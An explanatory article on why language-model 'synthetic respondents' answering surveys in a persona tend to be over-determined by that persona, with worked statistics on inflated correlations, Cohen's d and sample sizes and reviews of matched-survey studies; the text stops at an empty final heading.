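# Why AI-simulated survey respondents can be more polarised than people, and how this inflates effect sizes

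## Simulated respondents and how effects are measured

A synthetic respondent is a language model that answers a survey or an experiment in the role of a person the researcher has described. Pollsters, psychologists and market researchers collect thousands of these answers and analyse them as if they came from people. A set of such answers is called a synthetic sample, or silicon sample. The method is cheap and quick, but in many studies the description determines the model's answers much more strongly than the same facts determine real people's answers. Conservatives and liberals, or anxious and calm people, then appear further apart than they are, and effect sizes, which measure the strength of a link or a difference, come out too large.

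A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Nothing in it corresponds to the opinions of any one nurse in Leeds. To get an answer from "her", a researcher puts a description, the persona, in front of the survey question and asks the model to reply as that person would. This is persona conditioning. An invented prompt with a trait score and a preference question could read:

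> Answer as the following person. You are 46 years old, live in a mid-sized town and work in an office. On a personality questionnaire you scored 4 out of 5 for openness to experience.
>
> You have a free week. Would you rather spend it in a place you know well or in a place you have never seen? Reply with one number from 1 (certainly the place I know) to 7 (certainly the new place).

The model might return a 6. The researcher then changes the score in the description to 2, asks again, and repeats this with a few hundred more descriptions, producing a spreadsheet that looks like ordinary survey data. But the model receives only the description, while real office workers with a score of 4 also differ in ways the description leaves out, such as their health and family. Statisticians use the term "residual variation" for the differences that remain among people who share a description, and the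 procedure doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will include any.

Published prompts are longer but have the same structure. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) prints one in full. It gives the model the role of a consumer and lists a country, nine facts such as age and household size, and 21 answers about personal values. It then asks how worried this person is about climate change, offers five answers and tells the model to return only one of them. Each question is sent in a separate call, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

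### Origin and present uses

The term "silicon sample" comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) rewrote the characteristics of participants in American surveys as short first-person backstories and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue the text. The preprint appeared in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In one of the paper's three studies, the model listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans. In another, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to a vote for each candidate. In the third, it chose answers in an interview format. The researchers wanted to reproduce the distribution of answers across a group and did not claim to match any individual in it.

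Researchers now use simulated respondents in several ways. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe researchers who replace human answers with synthetic ones, for instance to study small minorities or to run questionnaires that would exhaust a person. Others simulate a planned study to find confusing instructions or choose among designs, and then run it on people. A third group combines a small human sample with a large synthetic one and uses the human answers to correct the synthetic ones. In a replacement study, an inflated effect becomes the published result, whereas in a simulation used for planning, it may persuade a researcher that forty participants are enough when the true effect needs four hundred.

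Commercial use of simulated respondents has grown quickly. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, mention a startup, Simile, that raised $100 million, and Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, list three other companies that sell simulated respondents. Karpas's podcast *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) discusses how political campaigns can test messages on focus groups of synthetic voters. Developers also use large persona datasets, such as Nemotron Personas, to train and evaluate language models (*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, 2026).

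### Four ways to describe a person

The shortest personas are demographic profiles. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, took eight attributes from the records of American participants in the World Values Survey: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They wrote each attribute as a clause before the question, and also asked every question without a persona to isolate the persona's effect. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that an age of 65 can also imply retirement, poor health or a lower income, though the prompt mentions none of them.

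Psychologists more often build the persona from questionnaire scores. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the 20 answers that each of 816 Chinese participants had given to a Big Five inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models then completed nine other scales, on topics such as stress and coping, as the same person. The invented prompt above gives the model a score labelled with the trait's name. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) avoids this by building each persona from one real person's word-for-word answers to one questionnaire and having the model complete a different one.

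A life story replaces the list with several paragraphs of biography. Yu and colleagues built their public platform on this approach, which they contrast with one-line prompts such as "35-year-old Hispanic woman". A language model writes each story by answering interview questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history study. It then answers demographic questions in character, and the platform stores the probability that the narrator belongs to a given age group or sex. The narrators are not real people, although researchers can later pair each story with a survey participant of similar background. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses a shorter version, in which a model expands sex, age, education and income into 120 to 150 words, including hobbies and a most memorable experience. Suchecki and Florès deliberately kept model-written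 text out of their personas. If a model writes the character, it creates part of the consistency between the character and the answers.

A digital twin draws on detailed data about one identifiable participant. Peng and colleagues built theirs from answers to over 500 questions, roughly 128,000 characters per person, covering personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, among other topics. The twin and the human then answer the same new questions. In this matched design, each synthetic respondent is based on one real respondent, whose own answers are the benchmark. A matched design does not require a digital twin. Taday Morocho and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also started from real individuals, but with far less information about each.

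### What the model returns

Most studies record a single choice, like the 6 above. Others record a probability for each option. The researcher can read it from the model's internal scores for the next word, ask the model to write out a percentage for every answer, or ask the question many times and count the answers. A third approach uses free text. The model either reasons in writing before it chooses, or answers in its own words and a second call sorts the text into one of the options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such procedures on political surveys and found that the choice of procedure changes the results considerably.

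The formats can give different results, especially when measuring how much variety a sample contains. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced two different destinations, while a single request for a list with probabilities produced 35. Researchers must also choose how to score the answers. If a model puts 10% on answer 4, 60% on answer 5 and 30% on answer 6, a researcher can record the most likely answer, 5, or the probability-weighted average, 5.2. The choice makes little difference here, but if a model puts 51% on "yes" and 49% on "no", recording the most likely answer for a thousand identical personas gives a thousand "yes" responses.

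### Measuring an effect

Suppose eight real people answer the question about the free week. Four have an openness score of 2 and answer 1, 2, 4 and 5. The other four have a score of 4 and answer 2, 5, 6 and 7. The two groups' average answers are 3 and 5.

The *regression slope* is the average number of points by which the answer rises for each extra point of the trait. The answer rises by two points on average when openness rises by two, so the slope is 1.0. *Correlation*, written r, has no units and measures how closely scores and answers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 a line doesn't help predict the answer. Here r is 0.5. Openness helps predict the answers, but it predicts poorly for the open-minded person who would rather stay in a familiar place (the 2).

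*R-squared* is the share of the variation in answers that a prediction from the trait accounts for. The squared distances of the answers from the overall average of 4 add up to 32, and their squared distances from the average of each person's own group add up to 24. The openness score therefore accounts for 8 of the 32, which gives an R-squared of 0.25, the square of the correlation. *Eta-squared* is the corresponding share when the predictor is a set of unordered categories, such as regions or religions. If the two groups were four northerners and four southerners who gave these same eight answers, eta-squared would also be 0.25.

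*Cohen's d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread within the groups. Within the two groups that spread is 2 points (√(24/6), where 6 is the number of people minus the number of groups), so a gap of 2 gives a d of 1.0. In an experiment, the two groups are the people who received the treatment and those who did not. Because the gap is divided by the spread, d grows when answers within each group are closer together, even if the averages don't change. Peng and colleagues therefore divide by the human standard deviation alone when they compare the average twin with the average human, a variant known as Glass's Δ.

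Slope and R-squared can also be used to compare whole tables of correlations. Suppose three pairs of traits correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among people and at 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 in a synthetic sample. When the synthetic correlations are plotted against the human ones, a straight line fits them perfectly, so R-squared is 1, but its slope is 1.5. The correlations are in the right order, but each is 50% larger than among people. Liu and colleagues call this structural amplification. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fit and slope separately, because a high fit alone can hide the exaggeration.

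### Three meanings of "polarised"

"Polarised" can mean that synthetic answers sit at the ends of the scale, that the gaps between groups are wide, or that the answers follow the persona too closely. The table compares the eight people with three invented synthetic samples that have the same openness scores.

| | Answers at openness 2 | Answers at openness 4 | Gap between averages | Cohen's d | R-squared |
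|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Extreme answers | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide gap | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 1, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Persona followed closely | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.67 |

Respondents can give extreme answers that are unrelated to their personas. In that sample, everyone picks a 1 or a 7, but openness has no effect on which one they pick.

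In the wide-gap sample, the group averages are 1.5 times as far apart as among the real people. Cohen's d and R-squared are unchanged because disagreement within each group has grown in proportion. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports exaggerated differences between demographic subgroups, meaning wider gaps between groups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) finds exaggeration on some topics and compression on others.

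The last sample looks the most moderate of the three because nobody answers near the ends of the scale. Both averages are exactly right, but d has more than doubled because most of the residual variation is gone. For example, the sample no longer includes a homebody with a high openness score. The persona now explains a larger share of the variation in answers than the same attribute does among people, which is what over-determination means from here on.

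The share of variance explained, R-squared, can rise because the persona moves answers further or because little else moves them. To separate these two cases, Suchecki and Florès add absolute explained variance, which is R-squared multiplied by the variance of the synthetic answers and divided by the variance of the human ones. For the closely following sample this is 0.67 × 12/32, or 0.25, the same as for the real people, so openness moves the answers no further than it does in people. For the wide-gap sample it is 0.25 × 72/32, or 0.56, more than twice the human figure, even though its R-squared is the same as for the real people.

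## How polarised answers inflate a correlation

A one-line model shows where the inflation comes from. Take the question about the free week again and write each person's answer as

> answer = slope × trait + residual

The trait is openness, and the residual is everything else that moves the answer. The arithmetic is shortest with a standardised trait, for which the average person scores 0 and the variance is 1, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. If the residual is unrelated to the trait, the variance of the answers is the squared slope plus the residual variance. The correlation is the slope divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

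> r = slope / √(slope² + residual variance)

Suppose that among people the slope is 0.2 and the residual variance is 0.96. The trait then contributes 0.04 to a total variance of 1.00, and r is 0.20. A language model's answers can differ from people's by changing more with each step of the trait, which raises the slope, or by reflecting fewer of the other influences, which lowers the residual variance. The last column gives the number of people a researcher would need to detect each correlation, calculated with a formula explained below.

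| | Slope | Residual variance | Total variance | r | R-squared | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 194 |
| Slope doubled | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 53 |
| Residual variance halved | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 29 |

With both changes, total variance falls by more than a third. The synthetic respondents are too much alike, yet the correlation is two and a half times the human one. This is possible because r depends only on the ratio of the slope to the standard deviation of the residual, and that ratio can grow whether total variance rises or falls.

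Cutting the residual variance to a quarter without changing the slope gives a correlation of 0.38, the same as doubling the slope. The two cases differ in absolute explained variance, which is 0.04 with the smaller residual and 0.16 with the doubled slope. Suchecki and Florès found that their two models ranked differently on over-determination and compressed variance.

A pattern close to the bottom row also appears with real questionnaires. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. Synthetic respondents used less of the scale than people did. The standard deviation across a respondent's own answers was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people. The models' answers to items meant to measure the same thing also agreed too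 well. The models also produced statistically significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another, on four of seven paths where the human data show none.

The slopes in that study were not obviously too steep. When the researchers changed only one fact in a profile, the answers moved about as far as real groups differ. Having a managerial role shifted them by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 among the employees. Education shifted them by 0.33, compared with 0.44. That makes missing residual variation the likelier cause of the excess coherence, though the test covered only job role and education, not the links between attitudes.

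### Small errors and extreme answers

A slope can double even when the model's errors are small and cancel out across the sample. Hullman and colleagues take the case of a regression of donations on political affiliation. If the error is the synthetic answer minus the human one, then

> synthetic slope = human slope + covariance(trait, error) / variance(trait)

In the worked example the trait's variance is 1, so a covariance of 0.2 raises the slope from 0.2 to 0.4. On average, the model overshoots by 0.2 for people one standard deviation above the mean in openness, undershoots by 0.2 for people equally far below it, and is correct for people at the mean. A researcher who checks only the sample average will find perfect agreement. High accuracy doesn't rule out biased estimates either. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model predicted 90% of yes-or-no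 labels correctly. A regression on the predicted labels was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Extreme answers raise r only when the end of the scale a respondent picks depends on the trait. If some respondents jump to a 1 or a 7 for reasons unrelated to openness, the jumps add to the residual variance. Doubling that variance to 1.92 while the slope stays at 0.2 lowers r from 0.20 to 0.14. Stretching the whole sample, so that every answer lies twice as far from the average, leaves r at exactly 0.20, as in the earlier wide-gap sample. But if everyone with above-average openness answers 7 and everyone below average answers 1, r is about 0.80 for a trait with a bell-shaped distribution. All three cases can produce a histogram with tall bars at both ends, so judging the correlation requires plotting the answers against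 the trait.

### What an inflated r costs in planning

Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. They combine this with a two-sided 5% test, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, use the standard formula for a correlation:

> people needed = 3 + (2.80 / atanh r)²

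The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for 80% power. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of people. The formula gives about 29 people for r = 0.50 and about 194 for r = 0.20.

A researcher who trusts the synthetic 0.50 will therefore recruit 29 people to look for an effect that is really 0.20. With roughly 18% power, more than four in five such studies would miss it. With 29 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is at least 1.8 times the true value. A published 0.40 then looks like decent confirmation of the simulation to someone expecting 0.50.

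Even in research on people, small studies exaggerate effects when only significant results are counted. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* simulates experiments with ten people in each group and a true difference of 5%. Among the significant results, the average estimate is above 35%. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* reports a similar pattern in real EEG recordings. Samples of 30 had about 10% power, and 98.6% of the significant features showed effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. A simulation that exaggerates the effect encourages researchers to use samples this small.

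### Measurement error in the human benchmark

So far the human correlation has served as the truth, but people misread questions, answer carelessly and change their minds from one week to the next. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that isn't error. Random error weakens a correlation in a predictable way, which psychologists call attenuation:

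> observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trait score × reliability of the answer)

Suppose the true correlation between openness and the preference for new places is 0.30, the openness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75, and the single question about the free week has a reliability of 0.60. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of 0.75 × 0.60, which is about 0.67. This gives 0.20, as in the worked example. A simulator that answered without random error could return 0.30, which would be 50% larger than the human figure but would match the true correlation. Liu and colleagues explain structural amplification as the result of models filtering out human error in this way.

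Comparing that 0.30 with the raw 0.20 makes the simulator look less accurate than it is. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* cites a warning by the psychologist Paul Muchinsky that a correlation corrected for unreliability is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one. A correlation from a noiseless sample is in effect already corrected. The same applies to differences between groups, although several published papers have claimed that reliability doesn't matter there. Karvelis and Diaconescu show that when error affects only the outcome, as in a comparison of treatment and control groups, the observed Cohen's d is the true d multiplied by the square root of the outcome's reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, a true d of 0.50 is observed as 0.39.

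Measurement error in the human data can explain a smaller residual more easily than a steeper slope. Random error in the answers adds to the residual and leaves the slope unchanged, so it could account for a halving of the residual variance from 0.96 to 0.48 if 0.48 of the variance in human answers were error. That corresponds to a reliability of 0.52, which is low but not absurd for a single survey question. Error in the trait score does flatten the slope, multiplying it by the square root of the score's reliability, so it could account for a doubled slope only if the openness questionnaire had a reliability of 0.25. Established questionnaires are much more reliable than that. Among the human employees in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, the scales for work performance and for attitudes to change had reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.92.

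The measurement-error excuse has other limits. Part of the residual reflects real differences between people, so a simulator without measurement error should still produce some homebodies with high openness scores. The persona also contains the person's measured score, which includes error. Some people score 4 out of 5 partly because of how they happened to read the items, so the best prediction of a 4-scorer's other answers is somewhat closer to the average than the score suggests. A model that treats the 4 as exact may reproduce the true link between openness and preference but still exaggerate how strongly the measured score predicts preference.

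Knowing the true correlation doesn't help much with planning a study either. A researcher who enters a true correlation of 0.30 into the sample-size formula gets a sample of 85 people. But the participants will answer with ordinary human error, which lowers the observed correlation to about 0.20, so the study will need 194 people.

### Building only "high" and "low" personas

A researcher's choice of personas can inflate r even if the model adds no polarisation of its own. A common shortcut is to write personas who are either very open to experience or not open at all, leaving out everyone in between. Psychologists call this an extreme-groups design. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, trace it back at least to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent.

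Dropping the middle widens the spread of the trait while the slope and the residual variance stay as they were. If the trait's variance is V instead of 1, the formula becomes

> r = slope × √V / √(slope² × V + residual variance)

If a trait is bell-shaped, keeping only the top and bottom thirds raises V to 1.47, which raises r in the worked example from 0.20 to 0.24. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters raises V to 1.86 and r to 0.27. Invented personas are often more extreme than that. If every persona sits two standard deviations above or below the average, V is 4 and r is 0.38, the same as if the slope had doubled. If the model also doubles the slope and halves the residual variance, a true correlation of 0.20 appears as 0.76.

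Preacher (2015) notes in *Extreme Groups Designs* that the slope remains unbiased, but advises against generalising r or R-squared from an extreme-groups sample to the population. The design was meant for detecting whether a relationship exists when measuring each participant is expensive, because it gives more statistical power for the same number of participants. Preacher and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Feldt's 1961 warning that the design can lead an experimenter to "exaggerate the importance of trivial results". The original justification mostly disappears with synthetic respondents, since a persona of average openness costs no more to run than an extreme one.

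Leaving out the middle also hides the shape of the relationship. A model might give almost the same answer for scores of 2, 3 and 4 and change it only for a 5, but a study with two groups would draw a straight line through that step. Combining two distant groups also inflates reliability, the usual check on measurement quality, because the gap between them adds variation that looks like good measurement. In a 15-item example from Preacher and colleagues, reliability was 0.81 in the whole population and 0.88 in the two extremes combined, but only 0.35 within either extreme.

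In 1903, Karl Pearson published a correction for range that can turn a correlation from extreme groups into an estimate for the full population. It requires the spread of the trait in both the sample and the population. A persona described only as "highly open to experience" has no known position on the scale, so the spread in a sample of such personas can't be calculated. Giving personas numerical scores that follow the real distribution avoids the problem.

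Splitting a complete sample at the median into "high" and "low" halves lowers the correlation instead of inflating it, because it discards the differences within each half. In the worked example, r would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. Karvelis and Diaconescu show that studies which split their data this way need considerably more participants, and they ask researchers to avoid it where they can.

### False precision from unlimited samples

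Budgets limit the size of human surveys, but a synthetic survey can have ten thousand respondents by the end of the day. At that size, a correlation of 0.02 between a trait and an answer is statistically significant, even though the trait explains only 0.04% of the variation in answers. The large sample doesn't inflate the effect size, but readers may wrongly take the small p-value as a sign that the effect matters.

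*Expressing Social Emotions (2026)*, for example, ran each prompt 190 times and counted every run as a separate participant. All the interactions between factors were significant, with test statistics far above those in the human study, but each explained very little of the variance. Repeated runs of one prompt differ little, and the statistical test treats that agreement as evidence from 190 independent people, when it only measures how consistently the model responds to the same text.

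A larger synthetic sample also brings the estimate closer to the model's correlation rather than the human one. If the model's correlation is 0.50, a thousand synthetic respondents give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.55. The human value of 0.20 is far outside it, and more respondents will only narrow the interval. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate this with a test question that 40% of real students and 60% of simulated students answer correctly. With six or fewer simulated students, the interval is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more it is so narrow that it misses the true 40%.

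Huang and colleagues limit the number of synthetic answers that enter the analysis. The researcher collects similar questions that people have already answered, computes an interval for each from a growing number of synthetic answers, and checks how often the interval misses the human average. For a 95% interval, the procedure picks the largest number of synthetic answers for which the intervals miss on at most 2.5% of the questions, both at that number and at every smaller one. For yes-or-no questions, Huang and colleagues interpret this number as how many real people the model can stand in for. If it is 40, ten thousand synthetic answers carry about as much information about the population as 40 interviews. The coverage guarantee holds on average across similar questions, so it can fail for any single one, and it depends on the new question resembling the old ones.

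## Surveys matched to real respondents: how much identity decides the answer

Large public surveys suit a matched design because they record each person's background and opinions. Both samples describe the same people, so if background predicts opinion better in the synthetic sample than in the human one, the difference must come from how the answers were produced. This makes matched surveys the most direct evidence on over-determination.

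### Fourteen thousand Europeans

Suchecki and Florès drew 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each respondent's persona had 31 attributes and followed the prompt described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini took on each persona and answered 15 questions that the real respondent had also answered. The questions covered trust in other people, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. Each model gave about 210,000 answers.

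The researchers next predicted each answer from the persona using ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps coefficients small to avoid fitting chance patterns when there are many attributes. They tested the predictions on people whose data had not been used to fit the regression. The persona accounted for 19.2% of the variance in the human answers, 69.5% in Gemini's and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's. The share was higher for both models than for humans on all 15 questions.

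The first three columns below give Suchecki and Florès's averages on the scale of absolute explained variance, where people's answers have a variance of 1. They distinguish a stronger response to the persona from a lack of other variation. The other three columns are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the paper.

| | Explained by persona | Residual | Total | R-squared | R-squared if only the explained part differed from people's | R-squared if only the residual differed |
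|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 | 0.19 | | |
| Gemini | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

(The R-squared values of 0.71 and 0.76 are slightly above the published 69.5% and 73.1% because the paper averages the shares question by question.)

Effect sizes are inflated both because the persona's attributes explain more variance and because less residual variance remains. With Gemini the two changes matter about equally, since either alone would raise R-squared from 0.19 to 0.43. With GPT-5-mini the loss of residual variance contributes more. A persona with 31 attributes has no single slope, but the square root of the explained variance plays the same role, and it is 1.8 times the human value for Gemini and 1.6 times for GPT-5-mini. The results for real surveys are therefore close to the invented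 case in which the slope doubled and the residual variance halved, except that the residual variance shrinks much more.

The averages hide large differences between questions. For the question of whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important things for children to learn, the persona explained about 1.22 on the human scale in both models' answers, compared with 0.23 for the same traits among people. A value above 1 means that the persona alone moves the synthetic answers more than all influences together move the human ones. Gemini's answers on whether most people can be trusted were similar, with 1.21 against 0.17. By contrast, the persona moved answers about interest in politics less than the same traits do among people, because nearly all the synthetic respondents chose the same option.

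The gap doesn't depend much on the regression method. When Suchecki and Florès replaced the ridge regression with a more flexible method that allows attributes to interact, the models' R-squared was still 3.5 and 3.7 times the human value, compared with 3.6 and 3.8 before.

### Real differences exaggerated, others invented

When the persona explains three times as much variance in a model's answers as in people's, the model may be exaggerating real differences, or it may be responding to facts that hardly affect people's answers. To distinguish these, Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer that real people with each profile's attributes would give, then measured how steeply each set of answers rises with that estimate. A slope of 1 means that differences between profiles are as large as they are among people. The average slope was 1.15 for Gemini, 0.91 for GPT-5-mini and 0.94 for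 the human answers themselves.

Those slopes are surprisingly ordinary, given that the persona explains two to three times as much variance in these models as in people. The variance that follows the human pattern can be estimated by combining the slopes for the 15 questions with the spread of the estimated averages. This calculation, which again isn't in the paper, gives about 0.32 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.19 for people. So roughly half of the 0.617 that the persona explains in Gemini, and more than half of the 0.468 in GPT-5-mini, comes from differences between profiles that don't separate real people in the same way.

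On average, GPT-5-mini barely exaggerates the real pattern, but it adds other links. That may be worse than exaggeration for a researcher who wants to know whether a particular trait predicts a particular attitude, since a strong synthetic correlation could reflect a link that is weak or absent among people. The average also hides some exaggeration. Gemini's slope was 2.0 for trust in other people and 1.6 for life satisfaction, and GPT-5-mini's was 1.3 for obedience.

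### Good at the type, poor at the person

The models' answers were more typical of a profile than those of real people with that profile. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer for the profile and GPT-5-mini's 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers.

The correlations with the actual matched person's answers are lower, at 0.28 and 0.26. The ridge regression, which had the same 31 attributes, is a fairer benchmark than a perfect 1, because the persona doesn't contain whatever makes one 47-year-old Polish woman differ from another with the same profile. The regression reached 0.44, so the models achieved about 60% of the correlation available from the persona. The profile determines the models' answers much more strongly than it determines people's, and the models' answers are partly wrong about how people with that profile respond.

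The synthetic respondents' answers were also off on average, by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. They reported more interest in politics, more responsibility for the climate and less religiosity than the people they represented. An error of this kind shifts everyone by the same amount, so it does not change correlations. Once Suchecki and Florès removed it, Gemini's answer was closer to the profile's average than the real respondent's answer was in 57% of cases, and GPT-5-mini's was closer in 62%.

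### Fifteen attitudes that move together

A synthetic respondent's answers also correlate more strongly with each other than a person's do. Suchecki and Florès measure this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. For 15 questions, the ratio ranges from 1, if all the answers rise and fall together, to 15, if no answer helps predict any other. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

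These figures are easier to interpret as correlations. For 15 questions, the ratio depends only on the average squared correlation between pairs of them:

> participation ratio = 15 / (1 + 14 × average r²)

Solving this for r gives a typical correlation between two attitudes, ignoring its sign, of about 0.20 among people, 0.38 in Gemini's answers and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini's. The typical correlation is therefore almost twice as strong in the simulated answers as among people. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a researcher relying on the synthetic data would plan for 53 to 58 people in a study of two such attitudes that needs 194.

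The models received each question in a separate call, so they can't have produced this consistency by remembering their earlier answers. A general narrowing of the answers doesn't explain it either, because the calculation standardises every question first and so ignores how widely the answers to any one question vary.

### One attribute at a time

Most users of synthetic samples want to compare groups, such as conservatives with liberals, rather than measure the joint effect of 31 attributes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares groups using ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of social attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The personas were short demographic profiles, and the American ones also included political views and party. Two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two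 Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) either chose one answer or gave a probability for each option.

For every question and attribute, Chen and colleagues calculated eta-squared once for the model and once for people. Their "stereotyping index" is the model's value minus the human one:

> index = eta-squared (model) − eta-squared (people)

The most striking example is confidence in banks. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Among Americans, the proportion with a great deal of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman looks after the home, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

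Those are extreme cases. The median index ranged from 0.026 to 0.136 across combinations of survey, model and prompt, excluding those with many unreadable outputs. This means an attribute typically explained between 3 and 14 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. That is still a lot when the attribute explains only 1.5% of the variation among people, but it is far less than the distortion in the banks example.

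Part of the median may reflect small samples rather than distortion. Chen and colleagues took the human figures from the full surveys, with thousands of people per question, and the model figures from about 100 respondents per question. In a small sample the group averages differ by chance, and eta-squared counts those differences as explained variation. With 100 people in seven groups, an attribute that has no effect will appear to explain about 6/99 of the variation on average, or 0.06. The bias grows with the number of groups, so it is only about 0.01 for sex, which has two categories here, and comparisons between countries need the most caution. The paper's bootstrap intervals don't remove this bias, because they resample the same small set of respondents. A fairer test would have calculated the human figures from the same hundred people. The banks result of 0.67 is still far too large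 to be explained by chance.

### Gaps between segments

Chen and colleagues also examined how synthetic answers could affect a marketing or policy team's choice of target group. They compared the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale. When Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one answer, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times its real size on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across all four models, the typical gap ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times its real size.

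The team would also often have picked the wrong group, because Sonnet's highest-scoring group differed from the real one in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, Sonnet showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real groups differed by ten or less. This figure reached 41% for Haiku and the larger Llama model. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real education groups differed by less than five points, while Sonnet's simulated groups differed by 74.

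Small samples are an even bigger problem for these figures than for the index, because the gap is measured between the highest and lowest groups, and chance pushes those apart. In a sample of 100 real people split equally among seven groups, chance alone would usually put more than 25 points between the highest and lowest groups, even if the true share with great confidence in banks were 18% in every group. A human sample of that size would therefore also seem to inflate gaps and show false divisions when compared with the full survey. Chance is unlikely to explain the 74-point gap, which has a 95% interval of 60 to 86 points. The typical two- to fourfold inflation is less certain, and the wrong-group rates are hard to interpret where the real groups are nearly level.

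Ratto compared three models with ten American and Canadian surveys and found that the models rarely matched the surveys on which groups differ most. This gives some independent support to the wrong-group finding.

### Losing to a lookup table

Chen and colleagues tested how well the models predict answers from the demographic facts they rely on so heavily. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. For the American survey, the table matched people on education, race, sex and political views, and used broader groups when fewer than 20 people matched. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

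The table predicted 58.9% of the American answers correctly, as did the best model, while an ordinary logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models that had to choose one answer were right 17% to 25% of the time. Exact matches are a harsh standard because these scales often have ten points, but the models also missed by more scale points on average than the table did. This comparison pools all the questions and scores the models and the table on the same people, so it avoids the small-sample problem with the gaps.

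Ratto used an even simpler baseline, which ignored group differences and gave every group the survey's overall average answer. This was more accurate than using the models' persona-based answers for each group.

Improving the overall distribution doesn't fix the problem either. When Sonnet gave probabilities on the World Values Survey instead of choosing one answer, the mismatch between its overall distribution and the human one fell from 0.274 to 0.037 (0 means identical), but the median index barely changed, from 0.107 to 0.103. On the American survey, the distribution also improved, but the index rose from 0.081 to 0.104. A researcher who checks only the overall percentages would see a large improvement and miss that group membership still explains too much.

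### Are the individual answers more extreme?

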